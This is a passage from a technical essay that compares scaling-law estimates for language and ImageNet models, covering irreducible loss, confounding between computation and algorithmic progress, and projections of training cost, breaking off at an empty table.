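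In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that network size and data should grow at the same rate, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra computation into larger networks. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computation as the earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it did better on a large range of tasks. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues leaving out embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and make up a large share of a small network.

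Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with separate terms for network size and data:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}.$$

*A* and *B* are constants. For the part of the loss above 1.69, the exponent for computation is 1/0.34 + 1/0.28, or about 6.5. This is less than a third of the exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, and most of the difference comes from subtracting 1.69 from the loss.

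### How irreducible loss distorts an exponent

Even a perfect model could not always predict the next word, because most sentences can continue in several sensible ways. The loss that remains however large the network and dataset become is called irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated at 1.69 for their text. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the power law applies to the loss above this floor, so the floor has to be subtracted before taking logarithms. Otherwise the points lie on a curve, and the slope of a line fitted to them depends on which part of the curve the data cover.

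Section 4's formula for an error with an unreachable part gives the size of the effect. The apparent exponent is the true one multiplied by *L*/(*L* − *f*), where *f* is the floor. With a true exponent of 6.5 and a floor of 1.69:

| Loss | Loss above the floor | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.31 | 11 |
| 3.0 | 1.31 | 15 |
| 2.5 | 0.81 | 20 |
| 2.0 | 0.31 | 42 |

Kaplan and colleagues fitted no floor, and their exponent of 20 falls within this range. The match at a loss of 2.5 is partly luck, since the two teams used different text and divided it into tokens differently, but exponents of 20 and 6.5 can describe much the same progress. The two formulas give very different predictions for further progress. Halving a loss of 3 would take a million times the computation under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, but it is impossible under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula because 1.5 is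 below the floor. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their results, though they noted that the loss would have to flatten out before reaching zero.

The floor is hard to measure because it lies beyond the data. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data and refitted the same formula, getting a floor of 1.82 and slopes of about 0.35 and 0.37. These slopes give an exponent of 5.6 for the removable loss. The changes to the fit are fairly small, but at a loss of 2.0 they raise the apparent exponent from 42 to about 62.

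The refit also showed that Hoffmann and colleagues had published implausibly narrow confidence intervals. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed this by recovering the individual training runs from a published graph. For the exponent that governs how network size should grow with computation, the interval should have been about 0.045 wide instead of 0.001. The central estimate of 0.50 was unaffected. Controlled experiments are less noisy than a collection of other people's results, but researchers can still overstate the precision of their estimates.

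Studies still differ on whether to include a floor, a constant added to the power law. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, included one when fitting models of images, video, mathematics, and pictures paired with text. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) left it out to make different designs easier to compare. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also left it out, and standard language models still followed an approximate power law over the budgets tested. Omitting the floor matters little when comparing models within the range of the data.

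A good fit does little to ensure accurate predictions beyond that range. In *Skaling* (2026), Hoffmann and colleagues' formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in one large set of training runs, yet its prediction error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as within it. A newer formula roughly halved the error inside the range but barely reduced it far outside. The across-paper regression for ImageNet has an R-squared of 0.71 and includes no floor on error.

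### Experiments on image models

Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, ran the image experiment closest to Thompson and colleagues' question. They trained transformers for images with between 5 million and 2 billion parameters, on between 1 million and 3 billion images, and then measured their error on ImageNet. For each amount of computation they looked at the best model, a line known as the frontier. It followed a power law over more than a hundredfold range of computation but bent at both ends, so they fitted

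$$E = a\,(C + d)^{-b} + c.$$

The constant *c* is the error that would remain with unlimited computation. The constant *d* accounts for the smallest models, which did better than a power law predicts because even a trivial guess is sometimes right. A straight line fitted across the whole range, including both bends, would be flatter than the middle section, so it would give too high an exponent.

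Wrong or ambiguous labels probably account for part of the floor. Zhai and colleagues' largest model labelled 90.45% of ImageNet images correctly, 1.9 percentage points more than an earlier vision transformer. On ReaL, a version of the test with reassessed labels, its lead was only 0.09 points. Some of the apparent progress at low error rates may therefore come from matching peculiarities of the original labels.

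The exponent can depend on the training data even when the model design is fixed. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues studied models that learn to match pictures with captions from the web. These models can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet, by choosing the category description that best matches each photograph. Cherti and colleagues trained their own family, OpenCLIP, on up to 2 billion pairs of pictures and captions, and compared it with OpenAI's CLIP models, which have the same designs but were trained on a private dataset.

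OpenCLIP's slope was 0.11, an exponent of about 9, and CLIP's was 0.16, an exponent of about 6. Halving the error would take roughly 550 times the computation for OpenCLIP and 76 times for CLIP. The main difference in training method was the number of examples the models processed at once, but tests showed that this had little effect, so Cherti and colleagues suspected that the difference in slope came from the data. However, CLIP's slope is based on only three models, and OpenCLIP improved faster than CLIP on another task, finding the picture that belongs to a caption.

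OpenCLIP's slope is the same as that of the 2020 ImageNet regression, probably by coincidence. OpenCLIP's slope describes the best models at each level of total training computation, without ImageNet training, while the regression describes the average trend across 51 ordinary ImageNet models and measures computation in operations per pass.

More recent work on such models casts doubt on Hestness and colleagues' finding that better methods don't change the slope. *Model Steering* (2025) used a trained model to guide the training of new ones, and the new models' ImageNet error fell faster with computation than OpenCLIP's. The experiment covered only an eightfold range in the number of examples processed, so the steeper slope may not hold over a wider range.

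*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) guards against that problem by fitting the curve only to training runs below a chosen amount of computation, then comparing the curve's predictions with runs that used more. A study that combines results from different papers could do the same by setting aside its largest models before fitting the line.

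### Thompson and colleagues' defence

In the 2022 version, Thompson and colleagues argued that experiments miss innovation because an experiment covers only the models its authors decide to build. Results from many teams do include the improvements that researchers made along the way. As an example of an experiment's limits, they wrote that Kaplan and colleagues studied only language models trained with the Adam algorithm. In fact, Kaplan and colleagues trained their largest models with Adafactor, a different algorithm.

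On this reasoning, performance should improve faster with computation across the field than within one family. Thompson and colleagues expected this but did not consistently find it. On ImageNet, ResNets and NASNets, whose basic design came from an automated search, both improved much faster than the field. The exponent for NASNets was 5.3, against 12.2 for the field. EfficientNets, whose designers increased depth, width and image resolution together, had an exponent of 12.3, close to the field's. All these exponents are based on operations per pass, because the papers on the individual families did not report enough to calculate total computation.

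To explain the fast-improving families, Thompson and colleagues distinguish scaling up, which improves on the best results, from scaling down, which measures how much worse a good model gets with less computation. A family can have a steep slope just because its small models are bad. Suppose that a large model has an error rate of 20% with 100 units of computation, and a small model from the same family has an error rate of 40% with one unit. The exponent is 6.6. If tuning the small model properly reduces its error rate to 30%, the exponent rises to 11.4. The family now appears to scale worse, even though the only change is a better small model.

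Thompson and colleagues give the extreme example of an excellent model that becomes useless with one fewer operation. Its slope would make it look like it scales better than any other model. They point to a similar problem in parallel computing, where one algorithm that "scaled well" was slower on 128 processor cores than an ordinary algorithm on a single core.

The argument is sound, but how far it applies depends on whether the small models are as well designed for their budgets as the large ones. The direction of scaling is not really the problem, since a line has the same slope from either end. The objection has some force for ResNets and NASNets, whose designers were trying to build good classifiers, not to measure a scaling law. It applies less to the main scaling experiments. Hestness and colleagues searched for the best network at each dataset size, Zhai and colleagues used the best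 model for each amount of computation, and Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best division of each budget between network size and data.

Poor tuning can also distort the slope in the other direction. Hestness and colleagues found that their largest models were harder to train and tended to fall short of the trend until the team adjusted the training settings. Leaving large models poorly tuned flattens the line and makes the exponent too high.

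### What the NASNet and EfficientNet comparisons prove

Thompson and colleagues' main evidence against the steep slopes is a projection. If NASNets kept improving at their measured rate, a NASNet using as much computation as XCiT-L24, one of the largest vision models in the comparison, would have an error rate of 6.85%, more than two percentage points lower than that of the best model in the 2022 collection. No NASNet had reached an error rate that low, and Thompson and colleagues took this as a strong sign that NASNets do not scale up as well as their exponent suggests.

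Thompson et al. are probably right that a giant NASNet would not reach 6.85%, but the lack of a NASNet that size in the comparison is weak evidence for this, since researchers may have moved on to other designs. Even if someone had built one and it had fallen short, the weakness of small NASNets would be only one possible explanation. The larger model might also have had too little training data or come close to the minimum error set by bad labels, and a straight-line extrapolation would account for neither. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to improve the small NASNets and train larger ones on more data.

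Thompson and colleagues discount the fast improvement of ResNets because these models were no longer competitive with the best ones. Researchers later made ResNets competitive again by changing how they trained and enlarged them. A family's results depend on its training recipe as well as its design, so an exponent from the original paper may be a poor measure of what the design can do.

The EfficientNet comparison is more convincing because these models were close to the best available at most levels of computation, so weak small models are unlikely to have distorted the slope. Thompson and colleagues suggest that EfficientNet's design already includes many of the field's innovations, which would explain why the exponents, 12.3 and 12.2, are so close. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because EfficientNets were popular and some are probably in the field's data, and because the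 field's exponent is uncertain by well over one in either direction.

The figure of 12.2 also helps explain why the main ImageNet exponent rose between the two versions. The description by Thompson and colleagues implies that they refitted the 2022 data using operations per pass, the old measure. If so, the old measure gives almost the same exponent as total operations (12.2 compared with 12.1), and most of the rise would come from the different set of models, not the change of measure.

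The table below gives the main results on the study's scale. The exponents for Hestness, Kaplan, Cherti, Hoffmann and their colleagues are converted from published slopes.

| Source | Models | Measure of error | Measure of computation | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | ResNets on growing ImageNet subsets | top-1 error | total | about 5 |
| Thompson and colleagues | NASNets | top-1 error | per pass | 5.3 |
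| Thompson and colleagues | EfficientNets | top-1 error | per pass | 12.3 |
| Thompson and colleagues | the field, 2022 | top-1 error | per pass | 12.2 |
| Cherti and colleagues | OpenCLIP | top-1 error, no ImageNet training | total | about 9 |
| Cherti and colleagues | OpenAI's CLIP | top-1 error, no ImageNet training | total | about 6 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | language models | whole loss | total | about 20 |
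| Hoffmann and colleagues | language models | loss above the floor | total | about 6.5 |

### Two different questions

An experiment on one family answers the question of what more computation does to a fixed method. An across-paper estimate describes how much computation a whole field used as it improved, with better methods arriving at the same time. A simple model connects the two. Let *G* be the factor by which better methods stretch each unit of computation, so that

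$$E = k\,(G C)^{-s}.$$

With a fixed method, *G* doesn't change and the exponent is 1/*s*. If *G* grows across the field as the power *g* of computation, then

$$E \propto C^{-s(1+g)}, \qquad \text{field exponent} = \frac{1}{s(1+g)}.$$

For example, suppose the exponent for a fixed method is 12 and methods become twice as efficient each time computation quadruples. Then *g* is 0.5 and the field's exponent is 8. Someone who attributed the 8 to computation alone would expect to halve the error with 256 times the computation, but a fixed method would need 4,096 times.

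A single-family experiment is therefore more useful to a team deciding whether to train a larger version of its current model, preferably an experiment that tunes the model at every size, increases the data along with the network and allows for a floor on the error. The across-paper estimate is better suited to a historian or an economist who wants to know how much computing power progress used, including the computing used by teams that chose less efficient methods. Because the two exponents measure different things, neither is a correction of the other.

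Thompson and colleagues go further and say that their approach is more reliable for estimating future progress. It has the advantage of including innovation, but it assumes that innovation will accompany growth in computation at the same rate as in the past. If computing budgets stopped growing and researchers kept finding better methods, errors would still fall, but the across-paper line would predict no improvement.

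## Separating computing power from better algorithms

Over the decade after AlexNet, ImageNet models used more computation and better methods, such as improved network designs and training recipes. A regression of error on computation alone attributes some of the methods' effect to computation, a problem called confounding. The usual remedy is to add the missing factor to the regression. Nobody has a direct measure of how good a method is, so Thompson and colleagues used the year of publication as a stand-in.

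With *t* for the year, their equation is

$$\log_{10} E = \text{constant} - b\,\log_{10} C - c\,t.$$

Here *b* is the effect of computation among models of the same age, and *c* is the yearly fall in log error among models with the same computation. An identity of least squares connects *b* to the slope from a regression that leaves out the year:

$$b_{\text{without year}} = b + c\,\delta,$$

where δ is how many years newer, on average, a model with ten times the computation is. If the models with the most computation are no newer than the rest, δ is zero and leaving out the year does not distort the slope, however fast methods improve.

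### Adding the year to the regression

Thompson and colleagues ran this test on the ImageNet data in both versions.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of computation | operations per pass | total operations |
| Slope without the year | 0.11 | 0.082 |
| Slope with the year | 0.11 | 0.065 |
| Fall in log error per year | 0.04 | 0.022 |
| R-squared without the year | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| R-squared with the year | 0.55 | 0.82 |
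| Exponent with the year | about 9 | 15.5 |

In the 2020 study, the slope for computation did not change, and Thompson and colleagues took this as a sign that the dependence on computing power was real. The identity implies that δ is at most about 0.3 years in either direction, because *c* is 0.04 and the slope is unchanged to two decimal places. Networks with ten times the operations per pass were hardly newer than the others, so there was little confounding to remove.

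In the 2022 data, by contrast, adding the year to the regression lowers the coefficient on computation from 0.082 to 0.065. This drop implies a δ of about 0.77, so a model with ten times the total operations was on average nine months newer. The exponent rises from 12.1 to 15.5 (95% interval 13.3 to 18.5). With methods held fixed, halving the error then takes about 46,000 times the computation (interval 10,000 to 370,000) instead of about 4,400 times.

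The year is a crude proxy for better methods because it also reflects everything else that changed over time. Operations per pass do not capture how long a network trained, so if newer networks trained for longer, the 2020 regression counted part of that extra computation as better methods. This may be one reason its yearly gain is nearly twice the 2022 estimate.

Mistakes in recorded computation have a similar effect. They flatten the slope for computation and, because newer models tend to use more computation, shift some of its effect onto the year. The size of this shift can be estimated from the published 2022 statistics. If the typical mistake were a factor of two, the true exponent would be about 13.5 instead of 15.5, and the yearly fall in log error would be about 0.019 instead of 0.022. A tenfold increase in computation would then reduce error as much as nearly four years of better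 methods, compared with about three years under the published coefficients.

### Three years for a factor of ten

That exchange rate comes from dividing one coefficient by the other. Ten times the computation lowers the log error by *b*, and each year of better methods lowers it by *c*, so a tenfold increase is worth *b*/*c* years:

$$\frac{0.11}{0.04} \approx 2.8 \quad (2020), \qquad \frac{0.065}{0.022} \approx 3.0 \quad (2022).$$

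Thompson and colleagues rounded both the 2020 and 2022 estimates to three years. The other published statistics imply rough 95% intervals of 1.5 to 5 years for 2020 and 2 to 4 years for 2022. At the 2022 rate, the computation needed for a given error rate falls by a factor of about 2.2 a year, or by half every 11 months.

The same coefficients can be used to estimate how long it would take to halve the error, which means lowering its base-10 logarithm by 0.301. With computation fixed, better methods would take 0.301/0.022, or about 14 years. If computation also grows fourfold a year, the log error falls by 0.065 × 0.602 + 0.022, or 0.061, each year, and halving the error takes about five years.

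| Growth in computation per year | Years to halve the error | Total increase in computation | Equivalent gain from better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14 | none | about 43,000 times |
| twofold | 7 | 150 times | 280 times |
| fourfold | 5 | 930 times | 46 times |
| tenfold | 3.5 | 2,900 times | 15 times |

The last two columns in each row multiply to about 43,000 rather than 46,000 because the slope is rounded to 0.065. The third column shows the computation a field would actually use while halving its error, which varies almost twentyfold with the pace of spending. A field that spends slowly gets more of its progress from better methods, so it appears to need less computation.

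This weakens the claim that the across-paper estimate accounts for innovation. The regression without the year includes only the innovation that happened to accompany larger computation in the sample, nine months' worth for each tenfold increase. If computation grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months, and the field's exponent would be about 10 instead of 12.1.

Thompson and colleagues concluded in 2022 that better algorithms were encouraging but did "not alleviate the inflation in computational burden". The regression supports the narrower claim that, even among models of the same age, those with more computation did better. Whether the burden keeps growing depends on how fast people want errors to fall.

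### Retraining models to AlexNet's level

A more direct way to measure improvement in algorithms is to fix a level of accuracy and see how much computation successive designs need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 popular open-source models with few changes to the settings. Reaching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, so the computation needed halved about every 16 months.

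This avoids relying on other people's reports of their computation, but the result depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. An old design may need only a little more computation to reach a low accuracy, but may never reach a high one. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the computation needed halved every 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60%, every 6.7 months for 80% and every 0.7 months for 88%. The last figure is a poor measure of the rate of progress because it mostly reflects how badly early methods would do at a target close to the record.

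AlexNet's accuracy is also far below the best results. In 2020, Thompson and colleagues suggested that algorithmic gains might do more to reduce the computing power needed to match old results than to help set new records. Hernandez and Brown's experiment can't settle this because it measures only the first effect.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's model

Erdil and Besiroglu took up the question with their extended dataset of 124 models. Unlike the main 2020 regression, theirs used the total computation for training, and it treated the number of training images as a separate influence. They modelled accuracy *A* as a product of two terms:

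$$A = \sigma(x)\,\sigma(y), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

$$x = 0.889 + 0.159\,t + 0.154\ln C, \qquad y = 1.783 + 0.019\,t + 0.063\ln D.$$

Here *t* is the number of years since 2012, and *C* and *D* are computation and training images as multiples of AlexNet's. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so neither term can raise accuracy above 100%. Because the two terms are multiplied, a shortage of either resource limits accuracy. For AlexNet, the terms are 0.71 and 0.86, which gives an accuracy of 61%, close to the real figure of about 63%. Ten times the computation would raise the first term to 0.78 and accuracy to 66%. Unlimited computation would raise accuracy only to 86% unless the dataset or the methods improved.

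That ceiling may explain part of the high exponent in Thompson and colleagues' regression. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the error due to limited computation falls with an exponent of about 6.5. But for a network trained only on ImageNet in 2020, about 13 percentage points of error come from limited data, so around an error rate of 20%, the total error falls as if the exponent were about 19. In a regression without a term for data, the effect of having too few images can therefore look like a weak effect of computation.

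The yearly coefficients measure algorithmic progress. The coefficient for computation, 0.159, is clearly above zero, while the one for data, 0.019, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better methods therefore had mainly the same effect as more computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better methods halved the computation needed every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Halving every 4 months means a roughly tenfold gain each year, while halving every 25 months means a gain of about 40%.

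The interval is wide because 124 models are too few to estimate so many parameters precisely. Several quite different sets of estimates fitted the data almost equally well, and without some restriction, about 5% of resampled datasets gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore added a mild preference for coefficients near zero. They also assumed a constant pace of progress because most of their models were recent, and warned against reading the result as evidence that the pace had been constant.

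Thompson et al.'s estimated rate of algorithmic improvement is nearly twice Hernandez and Brown's. They suggest that AlexNet's accuracy, the target Hernandez and Brown used, is too easy. But Thompson et al.'s own halving time at 60% accuracy is 7.7 months, so the choice of target explains little of the gap. They also suggest that re-implemented old models would benefit from faster software libraries. That explanation seems doubtful too, since a faster library shortens training without changing the number of operations, and Thompson et al. estimated computation mainly from network designs and lengths of training.

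### Dividing the credit

When Erdil and Besiroglu divided the progress between computation and better methods, each source's share depended on which was counted first. Suppose an old model has an error rate of 40%. More computation alone would reduce it to 25%, better methods alone to 30%, and both together to 20%. If computation is counted first, it gets credit for 15 percentage points and methods for 5. If methods are counted first, each gets 10. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each source's credit over every order, which gives computation 12.5 points and methods 7.5.

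Applied to pairs of well-known models, with data as a third source, this gave the following shares:

| From | To | Better methods | Computation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that algorithms had mattered about as much as computation overall, more in the early years and less later. The shares assigned to each describe particular pairs of models and depend on the fitted curve, so they are less certain than their precision suggests. They do rule out interpreting the ninth power to mean that computation produced nearly all the improvement.

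### Language models and the same confounding

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, including Thompson, applied a similar method to text, using 103 transformers and 127 other models. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, for a total gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

Including the year in the regression was meant to separate the effect of computing power from that of better algorithms, but the two can still be confounded. If teams with large budgets also use better methods than other teams at the same time, the regression can misjudge both effects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for such correlations might cut the estimated progress about tenfold.

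Gundlach and colleagues, whose project Thompson supervised, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplied together, the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before the transformer, but the measured total was only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, raised the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

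### Gains that appear only at large scale

The missing factor may come from methods whose advantage grows with computation. An earlier experiment on images had suggested this. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Andrej Karpathy used modern techniques to more than halve the error of a 1989 digit-reading network without extra computation or data, but that a miniature vision transformer did badly at the same scale.

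The mathematics is simple. Suppose that the removable loss falls as $C^{-s_1}$ with an old method and as $C^{-s_2}$ with a new one, where $s_2$ is larger. The factor by which the new method reduces the computation needed to match the old one is then

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - s_1/s_2}.$$

If the slopes were 0.08 and 0.10, for example, *f* would grow as the 0.2 power of computation, and every hundredfold increase in computation would multiply the advantage by 2.5. If the slopes were equal, the advantage would be the same at every scale.

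To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The curve of loss against computation had almost the same slope for a transformer without the improvements made since 2017 as for a modern one. Most improvements thus shifted the curve without making it steeper, as Hestness and colleagues had found, but the move from LSTMs to transformers did make it steeper.

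Extended to the computing budgets of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, these curves give three sources of progress:

- 352 times from replacing LSTMs with transformers;
- 3.7 times from Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to increase data along with network size;
- 2.6 times from improvements that help equally at every scale.

Together they produce a gain of about 3,360 times, within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain depends on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20 times.

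Gundlach and colleagues got the figure of 352 by extrapolating far beyond the networks they trained. The figure is also sensitive to the slope for LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale well. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference in slopes by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. The finding that gains are modest at small scale is better supported, because it comes directly from experiments.

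Scale-dependent gains also make the rate of progress depend on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing amounts of computation. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to an ordinary transformer. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that this matters less inside AI companies, which probably compare new methods with those from a few months earlier. He is guessing about their practice and asks them to publish the data.

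For ImageNet, the regression that includes the year assumes that a year of progress is equivalent to the same multiple of computation at every scale. If some methods help only large models, the estimate that three years of progress equals a tenfold increase in computation is an average over the scales in the sample, and a team with little computing power should expect a smaller gain. Adding the product of the year and log computation to the regression would be a simple test of this assumption.

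### Estimates since 2025

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. The table converts the main estimates to common units.

| Source | Task | Gain per year | Time to halve computation | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet, AlexNet's level | 1.7 times | 16 months | 4.4 years |
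| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | ImageNet | 2.3 times | 10 months | 2.8 years |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2022 | ImageNet | 2.2 times | 11 months | 3.0 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet | 2.5 times | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | language | 2.8 times | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | language, against an LSTM | 2.1 times | 11 months | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | many benchmarks | 6 times | 5 months | 1.3 years |

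The first six estimates are fairly close despite their different methods, though several share data or authors. The last may be higher because progress sped up or because it measures something broader than one benchmark or the loss on text.

A constant yearly trend can fail. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models after pretraining, measured on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A trend fitted to the earlier years would have missed this change. The finding is not an estimate of algorithmic progress, because a curve of loss against time does not separate computation from methods.

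Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as adding that many took far less.

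Kaplan has access to training records that outside researchers lack, and he wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's computation had typically been too high. Studies that used such estimates for recent models would have understated algorithmic progress. However, his statement concerns general capabilities, which also depend on reinforcement learning after pretraining, so it can't be converted into an exponent for error on a fixed benchmark.

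### The computation needed to find better methods

Thompson and colleagues also wrote in 2020 that algorithmic improvement "may itself require complementary increases in computing power". If so, the year variable in their regression would partly reflect the growing amount of computing that researchers used for experiments.

Architecture search is the clearest case of computing power being mistaken for a better algorithm. The search uses a great deal of computation to find an efficient model, but anyone who counts only the final training run will credit the efficiency to a better method.

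A small experiment may not reveal the value of a scale-dependent method. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a method could do worse than other methods at small scale but better at large scale, so researchers who can't afford large tests might discard it. They suggest that limits on computing could slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as reduce the benefit from them. Kaplan credited algorithms with most of the recent gains but still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

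If computing stopped growing, halving the error would therefore probably take longer than the estimated 14 years. That estimate holds each model's computation fixed but assumes that methods keep improving at their historical pace, which was set while research computing was expanding. Estimating how much that pace would slow requires records of all the computing that research groups used, including for failed experiments, alongside their published results.

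## Projecting the cost of lower error rates, and how the projections fared

In the last step of their 2020 study, Thompson and colleagues used the fitted curves to project what lower error rates would cost. They took the rates for converting computation into dollars and pounds of carbon dioxide from Emma Strubell and two colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who had estimated in 2019 what it cost to train several language models.

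### The 2020 projection for ImageNet

The 2020 preprint gives two sets of figures, one for each form of the curve. The table converts them from gigaflops to FLOP.

| Top-1 error | Power law: FLOP | Power law: cost | Power law: pounds of CO₂ | Exponential form: FLOP | Exponential form: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (the best in 2020) | 10²³ | $1 million | 10⁶ | 10²³ | $1 million |
| 5% | 10²⁸ | $100 billion | 10¹⁰ | 10³⁶ | $10¹⁹ |
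| 1% | 10³⁷ | $10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10¹²⁹ | $10¹¹² |

The preprint measures computation in gigaflops, and the 1% target takes 10²⁸ gigaflops under the power law and 10¹²⁰ under the exponential form. The figure 10²⁸ is ambiguous without a unit, because it is the computation needed for the 5% target in FLOP and for the 1% target in gigaflops.

Going from 11.5% to 5% multiplies performance by 2.3, and Thompson and colleagues write that this takes 10⁵ times more computing. That can't come from the ninth power, since 2.3⁹ is only about 1,800. It matches an exponent of 14, which gives 2.3¹⁴, or about 116,000. Fourteen is the exponent for hardware burden, fitted to 13 models. With the headline exponent, the 5% target would have cost about $2 billion instead of $100 billion. (The two exponents use different measures of computation, so this is only a rough substitution.)

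The *IEEE Spectrum* article presents the ninth-power relationship and the $100 billion estimate a few paragraphs apart, with no indication that they come from different fits and no mention of the uncertainty. The published statistics imply an interval of roughly 8 to 50 for the exponent of 14, so reaching the 5% target could take anywhere from 800 to 10¹⁸ times the computation. The cost could therefore be anywhere from under a billion dollars to far more than the world economy produces.

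The exponential columns assume that equal rises in performance multiply computation by the same factor. Performance is 8.7 at an error rate of 11.5%, 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%. The published figures imply that each extra unit multiplies computation by about 14, so 11 more units take about 10¹³ times the computation and 91 more take about 10¹⁰⁶ times. The preprint fits a different exponential formula to its main ImageNet data, in which equal falls in the error rate multiply computation by the same factor. Under that formula, going from 11.5% to 5% takes only about 12 times the computation. Estimates for reaching 5% therefore range from 12 to 100,000 to 10 trillion times the computation, depending on the formula, and the data give little basis for choosing between them.

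Thompson and colleagues did not expect anybody to spend these sums, so they offered the projections as "a scale for the efficiency improvements" that the targets would require. A factor of 100,000 can serve that purpose only if it is roughly correct.

### From $100 billion to $1 billion

In their 2021 *IEEE Spectrum* article, Thompson and colleagues added a date by extending the yearly fall in the best ImageNet error rate, which would reach 5% in 2025. From a graph of error against computation, they concluded that a model with that error rate would cost $100 billion and produce as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. The date and the cost come from separate extrapolations, but they are consistent. Going from 10²³ to 10²⁸ FLOP in five years means tenfold growth every year, the pace the preprint reports for the leading systems from 2012 to 2019.

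In the 2022 version, Thompson and colleagues cut the price to $1 billion. The coefficients of their hardware-burden regression are enough to reproduce the new projection:

$$\log_{10} C = \frac{\log_{10}(1/E) + 1.111}{0.093}.$$

The published values of *C* are about 10²³ FLOP for an error rate of 9% (the best in the 2022 collection), about 10²⁶ FLOP for 5% and about 10³³ FLOP for 1%. The 10²³ figure is a point on the curve, not the computation that the record-holder actually used.

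Two changes explain the hundredfold cut. The 2022 curve reaches an error rate of 11.5% at about 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the 10²³ FLOP on the 2020 curve. Its exponent is also 10.8 instead of 14, so getting from 11.5% to 5% takes about 8,000 times the computation instead of 116,000 times, a further 14-fold reduction. Together the two changes reduce the computation by a factor of about 140, which becomes 100 when rounded to a power of ten, as the published figures are. Thompson and colleagues also updated the carbon figures and the rental price of their reference chip, Nvidia's V100, but prices had little effect on the cut because both versions work out at about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

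In the 2022 text, reaching a 5% error rate takes 567 times more computing, down from 100,000 times in 2020. Comparing the two figures makes the revision look even larger than it was, because the 567 is measured from an error rate of 9%.

The projections for the other tasks moved much further:

| Benchmark and target error | 2020: FLOP | 2020: cost | 2022: FLOP | 2022: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
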